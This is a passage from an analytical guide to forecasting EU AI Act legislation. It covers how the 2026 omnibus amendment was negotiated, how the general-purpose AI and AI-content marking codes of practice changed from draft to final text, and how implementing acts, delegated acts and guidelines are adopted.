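Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposal in the same direction on the high-risk dates, registration and the deepfake ban, and all three changes became law. This fits the earlier inference that wording in both mandates is close to settled. Averaging the positions of all three institutions would have produced a worse forecast, because it would have given weight to a Commission position that neither Parliament nor the Council wanted.

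Both institutions turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for these fixed dates. This is weak evidence that lobbying positions predict outcomes, since the dates were already in the proposal. The association also wanted a year to comply with the marking duty, but its members got four months.

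The original Act requires providers to register a system in an EU database if it is used in a listed high-risk area, such as recruitment, but they conclude that it poses no significant risk. Regulators and the public can see this claim in the database. The Commission wanted to end the duty. The EU's data protection board and supervisor objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, as did civil society groups in a February letter. In March, both mandates restored the duty in a simpler form. The law keeps the duty but removes two items from the information that providers must submit.

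The joint opinion was a good early guide to more than the registration outcome. It opposed the changes to AI literacy and asked for strict limits on the use of sensitive data to detect bias, and on both points the final law was closer to the opinion than the proposal had been. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted in March that the Council's position reflected some of these concerns. The opinion came seven weeks before the first mandate, so a forecaster can use such an opinion to identify which parts of a proposal are likely to change, though one case cannot establish a pattern.

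### The deepfake ban

Neither the leak nor the proposal mentioned apps that produce sexualised images of real people. Glismann and Köver (2026) reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that users of the chatbot Grok created millions of such images without consent within a few days at the start of 2026. By 13 March the Council's mandate contained a ban, and Parliament's followed on 26 March.

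In November 2025, a forecaster could at most have reserved some probability for an unknown addition such as this ban. In January the scandal made a ban plausible, because lawmakers had an AI law open for amendment and a deadline that would force them to finish it. From late March a ban was nearly certain, but its wording was still undecided.

The law prohibits anyone from marketing a system that is intended to produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The Council's mandate had included that material, while the research service's account of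 the committees' text mentions only images made without consent. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026.

A forecast of "a ban on nudification apps" would have been correct in March but missed the duty on general image generators to have safeguards, which may affect more companies than the ban on purpose-built apps. Glismann and Köver also quote the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, which fears that the limit to "identifiable" people will create loopholes.

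### What the trilogues settled

The mandates conflicted most over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, medical devices and toys. On 12 March several business associations had asked for these laws to deal with AI, so that manufacturers would not face overlapping requirements. Parliament took up this idea. The Council wanted the products to stay under the AI Act, with Commission guidance on how to comply with both sets of rules. The trilogue of 28 April failed over this dispute.

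The deal of 7 May gave each side part of what it wanted. It removed only the machinery law from the Act's main list of twelve product-safety laws. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices and the other products stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit particular requirements where the product law protects people equally well. It must adopt the delegated acts setting these limits by 2 August 2027. The Council's guidance also became law, with a deadline of 1 August 2027.

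BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the deal, fearing that machines would escape AI oversight and that the Commission could later exempt more products without a new law. The law allows such limits only if they don't reduce the overall level of protection. How much manufacturers gain will depend on the delegated acts, so the final text settles only part of this dispute.

Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure AI literacy, meaning that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and governments to encourage literacy. It expected the change to save companies about €223 million a year, more than half of the amendment's estimated savings of up to €429.5 million. The research service lists no Council change on this point, so the Council seems to have accepted the proposal. Parliament wanted companies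 to keep a duty to support their staff's literacy. Despite the estimated saving, the law follows Parliament, and it adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Council accepted the expansion of the AI Office's role but wanted national authorities to remain in charge of systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The law contains these exceptions and adds others, including critical infrastructure. It also gives the Office detailed powers to inspect companies and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. According to CMS, the leaked draft had left the Commission to set enforcement procedures. The leak was therefore a good guide to who would supervise these systems, but not to how much of the procedure the law itself would contain.

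### How the deadline affected the bargaining

If the talks had failed, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have taken effect on 2 August 2026, before the supporting standards existed and before all countries had set up their authorities. Parliament, the Council and the Commission all wanted to avoid this, so any bargaining model would have predicted a deal.

The negotiators needed a deal before 2 August, because the text still had to go through legal editing and formal approval. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication and 27 July as the date of entry into force. The law therefore took effect 81 days after the deal. At the same pace, a deal after 13 May would have taken effect after 2 August. When the talks failed on 28 April,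 there was still time to reach a deal, but probably not enough for many more failures.

The deadline also affects the content of the deal. The table applies the Nash solution, with and without a fixed cost of failure F, to the three clearest conflicts between the mandates. The model assumes that Parliament and the Council are the only actors and have equal power and salience. On each issue, 0 is the mandate closer to the existing law and 100 is the other mandate.

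| Issue | Outcome | Nash solution, F = 0 | Nash solution, F = 10,000 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking deadline | 33 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| AI literacy | 0 | 22 | 30 | 50 |
| Product-safety laws | 25 | 0 | 36 | 50 |
| Average miss | | 19 | 15 | 31 |

Parliament's mandate was closer than the Council's to the existing law on the first two issues, where the existing law is at −100. The −100 for literacy assumes that the old duty, the weaker duty and no duty are evenly spaced. On product safety, the Council wanted to keep the existing law, so its position and the existing law are both at 0. The outcome is at 25 because one of the twelve laws left the main list and the others may get partial exemptions.

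The deadline matters most in the row on product safety, where the forecast rises from 0 to 36 if failure is assumed to be very damaging, and to the midpoint if the damage is assumed to be unlimited. The negotiators settled between 0 and 36.

All three outcomes were in the half of the scale closer to the existing law, so the midpoint, which is the compromise model's forecast for two equally weighted actors, predicted too much change each time. This qualifies the earlier advice to leave out the reversion point when failure would have serious consequences. One explanation is that failure would have been less serious than the deadline suggests. Parliament and the Council already agreed on the new dates, so they might have passed a short law containing only those. The rules for AI in products were also not due until August 2027, so those who cared most about the dispute over them could hold out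 longer.

Three issues are far too few to choose between models, though, and a coder who knew the outcomes scored literacy and product safety by judgement. Nobody could have measured F in advance. In March, a forecaster could still have calculated the range from 0 to 50 for product safety and predicted that Parliament would get something, but less than half.

### What lawyers and journalists expected

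Slaughter and May expected a "challenging and highly scrutinised" process and warned that the dispute over data protection could delay the AI changes. The firm added that lawmakers might handle the AI part separately because of the August deadline. They did, and the omnibus on data and privacy is still under negotiation. The forecast was useful because the firm had identified this split as the condition for a quick result.

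Later forecasts of the timing were close. During the talks, OneTrust's *How the EU Digital Omnibus reshapes AI Act timelines and governance* (2026) gave 28 April as the earliest date for a deal, nine days before the negotiators reached one. Comments on content were mostly too vague to score. After the Council settled its mandate, the law firm Stevens & Bolton wrote that there was "still some way to go" before a final text, although that mandate already contained the final dates for high-risk systems and a ban on deepfake apps. Lewis Silkin came closer on the eve of the trilogues, describing the mandates as closely aligned on several issues and less so on others. The issues on which they aligned made up most of the final law.

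The European Parliament reports that it approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In the committees, 101 of 118 members had backed the mandate. Support fell from 86% to 65%, but more abstentions accounted for nearly all of the drop, and they didn't endanger the law.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The requirements for most high-risk systems did survive largely intact, so a forecaster asked in November 2025 whether the EU would repeal them should have answered no.

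A correct forecast can look wrong when checked against a news summary. On the day the Council approved the amendment, EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a three-month grace period for marking and limits on overlapping product rules through implementing acts. The law gives four months and uses delegated acts. The report did give the correct marking deadline, 2 December 2026, which is inconsistent with a three-month grace period.

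## Forecasting codes of practice from their drafts

Anyone forecasting a code of practice has to work from its successive drafts and the comments on them. The Commission has published two codes under the AI Act, one for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 and one for marking AI-generated content in June 2026. A forecaster can use the first to estimate how reliably drafts predict the final code, then test that estimate on the second.

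### How experts write a code

The Commission's AI Office chooses independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, and they write the text. The general-purpose AI code had 13 of them, in four groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The AI Office received 427 submissions before the drafting and 354 on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 on the second and 19 on the third.

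About 1,000 stakeholders took part, but not on equal terms. Companies that make the models had their own workshops. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and Parliament.

When the text is final, the Commission and the member states assess whether it is adequate. The Commission can then give it general validity through an implementing act. Each company decides whether to sign.

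### Why bargaining models fit codes badly

The compromise model requires each actor's position, power and salience. Comments on a draft reveal some positions, but nobody votes on the text, so power cannot be calculated from voting weights. Participants also do not adopt mandates. A trade association's comment is a list of requests, which the chairs can ignore because they do not need a majority.

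Companies have influence mainly because they can refuse to sign. Suppose a code's strictness is scored from 0, the bare minimum the AI Act requires, to 100, the strictest demand in the comments, and the Commission and governments would reject any code below 30. A company signs if following the code is less trouble than proving compliance in some other way. If three companies have limits of 40, 55 and 80, a code at 35 attracts all of them, a code at 50 attracts two and a code at 70 attracts only one. A forecaster cannot tell from an average of the comments which of these the drafters would choose. The range of workable texts matters more, as in procedural models.

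The Commission can get companies to accept stricter terms by making it more attractive to sign. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith, while companies that did not sign would have to show that their own measures were adequate. Even so, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A complete forecast therefore has to cover who will sign as well as what the text will contain.

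### The general-purpose code in four versions

| Version | Published | Commitments | Copyright measures | Performance indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 22 | 12 | 0 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 21 | 11 | 65 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has "measures" as its main headings, with "sub-measures" under them. Later versions call these "commitments" and "measures", and the table uses the later names throughout. Across all chapters, there were 57 measures in November, 65 in December and about 40 in the final text.

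These totals fell by almost half, mostly because commitments were merged. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) describes the drop in safety commitments from 16 in March to 10 in July as consolidation rather than removal. Each of the 22 subjects in the November draft still has a place in the final code, though some no longer have their own commitment. Whistleblower protection, for example, is now part of a commitment on responsibility within the company. A forecaster who used the November draft as a list of topics would have been right about all of them, but how strict each duty would be was much harder to predict.

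### Particular measures from draft to draft

| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Planned | 65 | Dropped | None |
| Security against theft of a model | Standard left open | RAND's level SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Company sets and justifies its own goal |
| Publishing safety documents | Framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as system cards | Summaries for every model | Summaries where necessary, none for models no riskier than an earlier one |
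| Keeping records of serious incidents | No period | 12 months | 3 years | 5 years |
| Checking training data bought from others | Reasonable checks before a contract | Assurances from the seller, sampling of public datasets | Asking whether the data's collectors respected robots.txt | No duty |
| Copyright opt-outs other than robots.txt | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts | Firm duty |
| Avoiding piracy websites | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures | Reasonable efforts | Firm duty |

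RAND, a US research organisation, defines SL3 as protection against well-resourced non-state attackers. A website's robots.txt file lists pages that automated crawlers should not visit.

The performance indicators were meant to make the code measurable. One in the December draft measured the engineering hours a company spends drawing out a model's dangerous abilities in tests. For the most serious risks, the target was 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. The drafters wrote in November that indicators were missing only for lack of time, and in December that the final code would have more detailed ones. Twelve weeks later they removed all 65. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned participants not to expect any in the final version, and the final version had none. The AI Act asks for indicators only "as appropriate",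 so the drafters were free to leave them out.

The requirement for outside evaluation changed early and then settled. The November draft would have required companies to ensure independent testing before releasing any model with systemic risk. The December draft exempted companies that could show their model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market and that had the expertise to judge this. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests. The drafters explained that providers feared a hidden approval system, while other participants wanted compulsory testing. The July text keeps similar exceptions for models no riskier than an earlier one and for companies that look for an evaluator without success.

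The list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to four. The November draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The December draft made automated research part of loss of control, and the final list omits discrimination. CAIDP, a US-based AI policy advocacy group, had asked the drafters to add large-scale violations of fundamental rights, so this part of the code moved away from what civil society wanted.

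CAIDP also counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the December draft and called for firm requirements instead. Such phrases are worth tracking because a measure can stay in a code but be weakened from a requirement to a recommendation. For example, the December draft obliged companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the March draft only encouraged them to.

### Changes after the last public draft

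The drafters published nothing in the four months between the March draft and the final text. In that time, the rules on security and on publishing safety documents became looser, although security level 3 (SL3) had been in both previous drafts.

The copyright rules mostly moved in the opposite direction. The drafters replaced "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" with firm duties, and required technical safeguards against models reproducing protected works. But they also set clearer limits on some of these duties. Companies must avoid a piracy website only if a court or public authority in the EU or European Economic Area has recognised it as a persistent infringer. The drafters also dropped the check on training data bought from others, which the March draft had already reduced to a question about robots.txt, although copyright law still applies to that data.

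Some requirements also became stricter. A company that builds a product on a model can now expect an answer within 14 days when it requests necessary information, whereas the March draft asked only for a timely reply.

Several members of Parliament objected to how this happened. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Andrews, quotes their letter, which complained that Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". They also alleged that public transparency provisions had been removed at the last minute and that rules on assessing risk had been weakened. The claim about providers is second-hand. If it is true, the companies' public statements in the last weeks were better evidence of the final content than the March draft, because the companies were reacting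 to a later, unpublished text.

By contrast, a European Commission timeline lists a briefing on 10 December 2024 for the AI Board, where member states are represented, and a meeting with Parliament the next day, about a week before the second draft came out.

Brando Benifei, who signed the letter and was a lead negotiator on the AI Act, said that providers had obtained important concessions but that Parliament's members had secured provisions on copyright and fundamental rights. The trade association CCIA Europe complained that the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse, while those on safety were more streamlined. Both accounts fit the table, where companies did better on safety and rightsholders did better on most of the copyright chapter.

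### How many measures survive

The seven measures in the table are a poor basis for estimating how often draft measures survive, since they are interesting partly because they changed. The copyright chapter is a fairer sample because it is short enough to follow every measure. The next table compares each draft's copyright measures with the final text.

| Draft | Measures | Firmer in the final text | About the same | Weaker | Gone |
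|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2024 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| March 2025 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these judgements could go either way. The complaints procedure from December counts as about the same because companies must now respond to complaints but rightsholders can complain about fewer things. A measure that became an encouragement counts as weaker rather than removed.

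Between 83% and 91% of the measures in each draft survived in some form. The rate did not rise as the code neared completion, although a forecaster would expect it to. One of the six measures in the March draft disappeared, and only one of the other five kept about the same force. The small number of measures in March exaggerates the amount of change, because the drafters had combined several measures into one, and a change to any part counts as a change to the whole. The three rows also follow many of the same provisions, so they are not independent tests.

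For another code, a forecaster might start by giving a measure in any draft about a five-in-six chance of staying in the final text, and less than an even chance of staying as strict. The fate of the performance indicators suggests that five in six may be too high for safety rules that go well beyond the law.

### Predicting which way a measure will move

The law behind a code is the best clue to how its draft will change. The March draft asked for "best efforts" to respect copyright opt-outs, but the Copyright Directive makes respecting them an absolute condition for mining protected works. Slaughter and May pointed out the mismatch in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* before the final text appeared. It is awkward for the Commission to approve wording softer than the law, and the drafters removed the softer wording in July.

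Draft measures that demand more than the law tend to become weaker. This happened to the measures on SL3 security and on publishing safety reports. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity and does not mention SL3 or any other standard. It also does not require companies to publish their safety reports, as providers had told the drafters. A forecaster can therefore compare each draft measure with the article it implements, and expect wording softer than the article to become firmer and detail beyond it to be relaxed.

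This rule has exceptions. The law sets no period for keeping incident records and no 14-day limit for answering requests, yet the code became stricter on both. These duties impose little burden, so companies probably had little reason to refuse the code over them. The rule also comes from looking back at a single code, so it needs testing on others before anyone relies on it.

The drafters' comments help to identify which measures will change. In November they attached open questions to the list of systemic risks, outside testing, security standards and the burden of publication, and all four changed. In December they wrote that they expected feedback on the choice of SL3, which lasted one more draft. Most of the copyright measures also changed, although the drafters had attached no questions to them. A question in a draft is therefore a good reason to expect a change, but the lack of one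 is only weak evidence that a measure will stay the same. In December the drafters warned that they might not have got to the parts they had left unchanged.

Objections from likely signatories deserve more weight than their number alone would justify. In December the drafters said they had narrowed outside evaluation and eased the rules on publication after hearing from providers. They kept both concessions and extended the one on publication in July. An objection matters most when it comes from a company that would be hard to do without and could credibly refuse to sign. But companies often call a draft unworkable and then sign, so a forecaster should look for several providers objecting to the same specific measure.

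The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI missed its target dates. NQA, a certification body, reported in December that the third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025, but it came about three weeks late. The final text came ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. The gaps between versions grew from 5 weeks to 12 and then 17. Missing the May deadline had no immediate consequence, but duties for general-purpose models would start on 2 August, and without a finished code by then the Commission could have imposed common rules. The drafters finished 23 days before 2 August. A forecaster should therefore find the date after which delay has serious consequences and expect that earlier targets may be missed.

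### Testing the lessons on the marking code

The second code covers the AI Act's duties to make AI-generated content recognisable. Six experts drew it up, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2025) describes two working groups, one on how providers mark their systems' output and how others can detect it, and one on how organisations that use AI disclose deepfakes and certain texts. The drafts appeared in December 2025 and March 2026, and the Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026.

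| What the general-purpose code suggested | What happened with the marking code |
|---|---|
| The final text comes out shortly before the duties start | Correct: 53 days before, compared with 23 |
| The subjects of the first draft remain | Correct for the main ones: marking by providers, and labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text |
| Three drafts before the final text | Wrong: two |
| About eight months from first draft to final text | Wrong: about six |

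The subjects were easy to forecast because they come from the AI Act, which no code can change. Timing was harder. A forecaster who added eight months to the date of the December draft would have expected the final text in August, after the duties started on 2 August. Counting back 23 days from 2 August gives 10 July, which is a month later than the actual date but still before the deadline. The drafters' announcement predicted the number of drafts better than the earlier code did. In the March draft, the European Commission (2026) asked for comments that would shape "the third and final version", and the next version was the final one. Together with the March 2025 announcement about indicators, this suggests that drafters' statements about the form of the next text are reliable when only one round remains.

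The lessons from the first code give a forecast of the marking code's strictness, which anyone can still check by coding its drafts in the same way. About five in six measures in the December 2025 draft should have survived. Wording softer than the AI Act's duty to mark content should have become stricter, and technical detail beyond that duty should have become looser.

The marking code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market have until 2 December to meet the marking duty, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text from its model Claude. A statement like this shows that a company is preparing to comply with the law, which it must do whether or not it signs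 the code, so a forecaster predicting signatures needs a statement about the code itself.

The meaning of a code continues to develop after its text is final. A taskforce of signatories to the general-purpose code held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, a year after publication. Participants discussed clauses in which a company reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an unsafe model. The AI Office said that companies could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. Even a word-for-word forecast of the July 2025 text would not have shown how the AI Office would interpret these clauses.

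## Forecasting implementing acts, delegated acts and guidelines

The experts who write a code of practice need companies to sign it. The Commission needs the votes of member states to adopt an implementing act. A delegated act takes effect unless it is vetoed, and the Commission can issue guidelines without anyone's consent. A forecaster should therefore read a published draft differently in each case.

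### How an implementing act passes

The Commission often consults national officials before it publishes a draft. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that a group under the AI Board, where national governments are represented, helps the Commission prepare the act on sandboxes. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that officials would discuss another act on 15 December 2025, three months before its draft came out. After publishing a draft, the Commission normally invites public feedback for four weeks.

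The draft then goes to a committee of member states' representatives. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the committee's procedure. A Commission official chairs the committee but does not vote, and must normally send out the draft at least 14 days before the meeting. Acts of general scope usually need a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

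The Commission must adopt the draft if a qualified majority votes in favour, and cannot adopt it if a qualified majority votes against. If neither side reaches the threshold, the committee delivers no opinion, and the Commission may adopt the draft unless a simple majority of governments opposes it, the underlying law forbids adoption without an opinion, or the act concerns certain subjects, including the protection of human health or safety.

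Suppose 12 governments with 40% of the population support a draft and 15 with 60% oppose it. Neither side has a qualified majority, so the committee delivers no opinion, but the Commission cannot adopt the draft yet because more than half of the governments oppose it. The Commission can amend the text or take it to an appeal committee, which votes by the same rule. If every government votes as before, the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, but the Commission may then adopt the act, because only a qualified majority against the draft can block it at that stage.

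### How often committees refuse

The Commission reports every year on these votes. The reports give the number of positive, negative and missing opinions and of cases sent to the appeal committee, and an accompanying document breaks the figures down by policy sector (European Commission, *Working of committees in 2023*, 2024). The reports come out late, and the one for 2024 is dated 27 October 2025 (European Commission, *The working of committees in 2024*, 2025).

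The European Commission adopted 1,494 implementing acts in 2016. When it proposed reforming the system in February 2017, it said that in 2015 and 2016 it had been obliged to adopt 17 acts on sensitive products, such as genetically modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate, although governments had taken no position for or against them. If it adopted about as many acts in 2015 as in 2016, that is roughly one act in 175. Governments must fail to take a position more often than that, because the 17 acts cover only sensitive products.

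The rate also depends heavily on the subject. Votes on authorising genetically modified food and feed had always ended without an opinion, including in the appeal committee. A forecaster who applied the general rate to those files would have been wrong about every vote, though usually right about adoption.

These figures cover only drafts that reached a vote, and the chair decides when to hold one. Until the committee delivers its opinion, any member may suggest amendments and the chair may present a new version. The chair must also look for the solution with the widest support. A chair who expects to lose will probably rewrite the draft or wait, and neither leads to a recorded negative opinion. Refusals are rare partly because drafts change before the vote, so a high adoption rate is not evidence that the published wording will be adopted unchanged.

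A later version of the draft is sometimes available. The Commission keeps a public register of committee agendas, drafts, voting results and the final drafts that follow an opinion. However, the regulation guarantees the public only the references to these documents, and a formal request for the text can take longer than the 14 days before a meeting. A chair who chooses a written procedure probably expects little opposition, because a government that stays silent counts as agreeing and any member can ask for a meeting instead.

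### Delegated acts and the right to object

Delegated acts rest on a separate treaty article. The Commission consults national experts, but they do not vote. After the Commission adopts an act, Parliament can object by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority. Under the AI Act they have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Neither can change the wording, so a forecaster only has to judge whether one of them would prefer no act.

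Some delegated acts will limit the AI Act's requirements for certain products. A veto would leave the full requirements in force. Parliament wanted these products out of the Act's main regime, so it would gain nothing by vetoing an act that it thought limited the requirements too little. The Council wanted to keep them in, so it could credibly veto an act that went too far. A forecaster should therefore expect cautious limits, closer to the Council's position than one might assume from the Commission's freedom to draft.

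### Which AI texts exist

Several texts under the AI Act have reached the public as drafts, and some are final.

| Text | Draft for comment | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing act on the scientific panel of experts | October 2024 | 7 March 2025 |
| Implementing act on sandboxes | 2 December 2025 | Not adopted by 1 April 2026 |
| Implementing act on evaluating and fining model providers | 12 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
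| Implementing act on proceedings over AI systems | Autumn 2026 | Under consultation in November 2026 |
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | None, only questions | February 2025 |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | April 2025 | 18 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on classifying high-risk systems | 19 May 2026 | Only a draft in May 2026 |

The two adopted implementing acts each took four to five months to go from public draft to adoption. The sandbox act shows that a draft can become outdated before the Commission adopts it.

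A sandbox is a controlled setting in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025) gives 30 December 2025 as the closing date for feedback on the Commission's draft sandbox rules, but the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* gives 13 January 2026. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), sent formal comments on 6 March. The act was not yet in place on 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

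The European Commission's draft *Establishment, development, implementation, operation and supervision of AI regulatory sandboxes* (2025) gives governments until 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes. Lawmakers were amending the AI Act at the same time, and the deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Anyone following the amendment could have predicted that the date in the draft would have to change, regardless of the feedback.

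In the rest of the draft, the committee cannot remove free access for small companies, apart from exceptional costs, or the three-month deadline for answering applicants, because the AI Act requires both. The Commission had more freedom over the five criteria for selecting projects and the compulsory fee for companies without an office in the EU, so a forecaster should expect any changes there.

### What changed in the act on model providers

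*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs how the European Commission examines general-purpose models and fines their providers. *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), from the marketing news site PPC Land, quotes many of the draft's provisions. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the trade association CCIA Europe sets out its objections to the draft article by article.

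| Point | Draft, March 2026 | CCIA Europe's request | Final act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | Four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | 21 days |
| Logs of the Commission's access to a model | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Delete this power | Provider may have to "disable" logging |
| Objecting to an outside expert | No procedure | A formal right to object | Provider may submit reasons, Commission may end the appointment |
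| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only on significant new evidence | Those words gone, examples of grounds listed |
| Method of sharing real-time data | Commission decides | Consult the provider | Commission decides, but may invite proposals |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | Yes | Delete, or hear the provider first | Yes |
| Length of the provider's answer | 50 pages | Allow exceptions | 50 pages |
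| Time limit for fines after an investigative step | Starts again | Pause, then resume | Starts again |

Nearly every article that CCIA Europe cites has the same number and subject in the final act as in the draft, so a forecaster could have predicted almost all of the structure from the draft. However, several details that matter to a company under investigation changed.

CCIA Europe made about 20 separate requests. The final act moves towards roughly half of them and fully meets none. For the reply period, the drafters chose 21 days, the midpoint between the 14 days in their draft and the four weeks requested. Negotiators in trilogues split numbers in a similar way, but CCIA Europe has no vote and nothing to trade.

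The drafters didn't always move towards the providers. CCIA Europe complained that the draft's list of ways to access a model seemed open-ended, and that it reached "all levels of access granted to employees". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised the same phrase and asked that access be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final act requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is close to that request, but it also makes explicit that access "is not limited to" what employees have.

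CCIA Europe opposed the emergency measures, arguing that the AI Act gives the Commission such powers only over AI systems, not over models, and that an implementing act cannot create new ones, but the power stayed. In the code for general-purpose models, which companies could refuse to sign, wording that went beyond the law tended to soften. Companies cannot opt out of a binding act, so it is less reliable to forecast that such wording will soften there.

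A wrong cross-reference in the final act suggests a late change. The act lets the Commission dismiss an expert on the basis of a provider's observations "pursuant to paragraph 4", but paragraph 5 covers those observations. Somebody probably inserted a paragraph above it and forgot to update the reference. The insertion may have been paragraph 4, which applies the AI Act's rules on protecting sensitive data to the experts and is similar to something CCIA Europe had wanted. If so, it was added after the clause on objecting to experts, which was also missing from the draft.

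This evidence doesn't show who caused which change, because governments could propose amendments until the vote, other groups also commented, and the feedback period closed more than three months before adoption. It covers a single act, compared mainly through one trade association's objections, so it gives only a rough starting estimate. When a well-organised commenter objects to a detail, there is about an even chance that the detail will change at least partly and a small chance that the commenter will get the full change it wanted.

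The timing was easier to forecast. The Commission had planned to adopt the act in the second quarter of 2026 and did so 20 days after the quarter ended. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the act entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers to fine model providers began.

### Evidence from the United States

Political scientists have studied the effect of public comments for longer in the United States, where agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined more than 30 such rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared what commenters asked for with how the rules changed. Agencies appeared to move final rules towards the wishes of business commenters, but not towards those of other commenters,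 and the effect grew with the share of comments that came from business.

Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, was less sure of a bias toward business. She read the comments on eleven proposed rules at three agencies and found that businesses dominated participation but did not have undue influence, partly because they often disagreed with one another. The two findings are consistent if businesses influence rules mainly when they are united. If so, agreement among commenters is a better signal for forecasters than the number of commenters.

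These studies measure the direction of change, not the share of provisions that survive, so they provide no survival rate to apply to the EU. The published draft may also be a somewhat better guide to the final rule in the US than in the EU. American courts can strike down a final rule that is not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which discourages agencies from making surprising changes, and no committee of governments can amend the rule just before adoption.

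### Guidelines

Guidelines need no committee vote, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. The Commission can freely change them between consultation and publication, and revise them again later.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models raised the compute threshold tenfold between the draft and the final text. In April 2025 the Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²² floating-point operations and it could generate text or images. The final threshold, PPC Land reports, is 10²³, which frees smaller models from the duties. A better forecast would have put the chance of a change high and expected the new figure to be a round power of ten. Averaging the draft figure with modest objections would have missed by a wide margin.

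The Commission published no draft of its guidelines on prohibited practices, so there is none to compare with the final text. It consulted on a set of questions in late 2024, and the public first saw a full text when the Commission approved the guidelines in February 2025. Forecasters had to work from the AI Act's articles and recitals.

Deadlines for guidelines are also weak evidence of when the guidelines will appear. The AI Act required guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) dates the draft to 19 May, more than three months after the final text was due.

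### A method for these texts

1. Find out who can stop the text. For an implementing act, count the governments likely to object and check whether they could form a qualified majority against it. For a delegated act, ask who would prefer the existing law. For guidelines, move on to the content.
2. Start with a probability of adoption above 95% for an implementing act that has reached public feedback, if the law behind it is stable. Lower it for subjects on which governments are regularly deadlocked.
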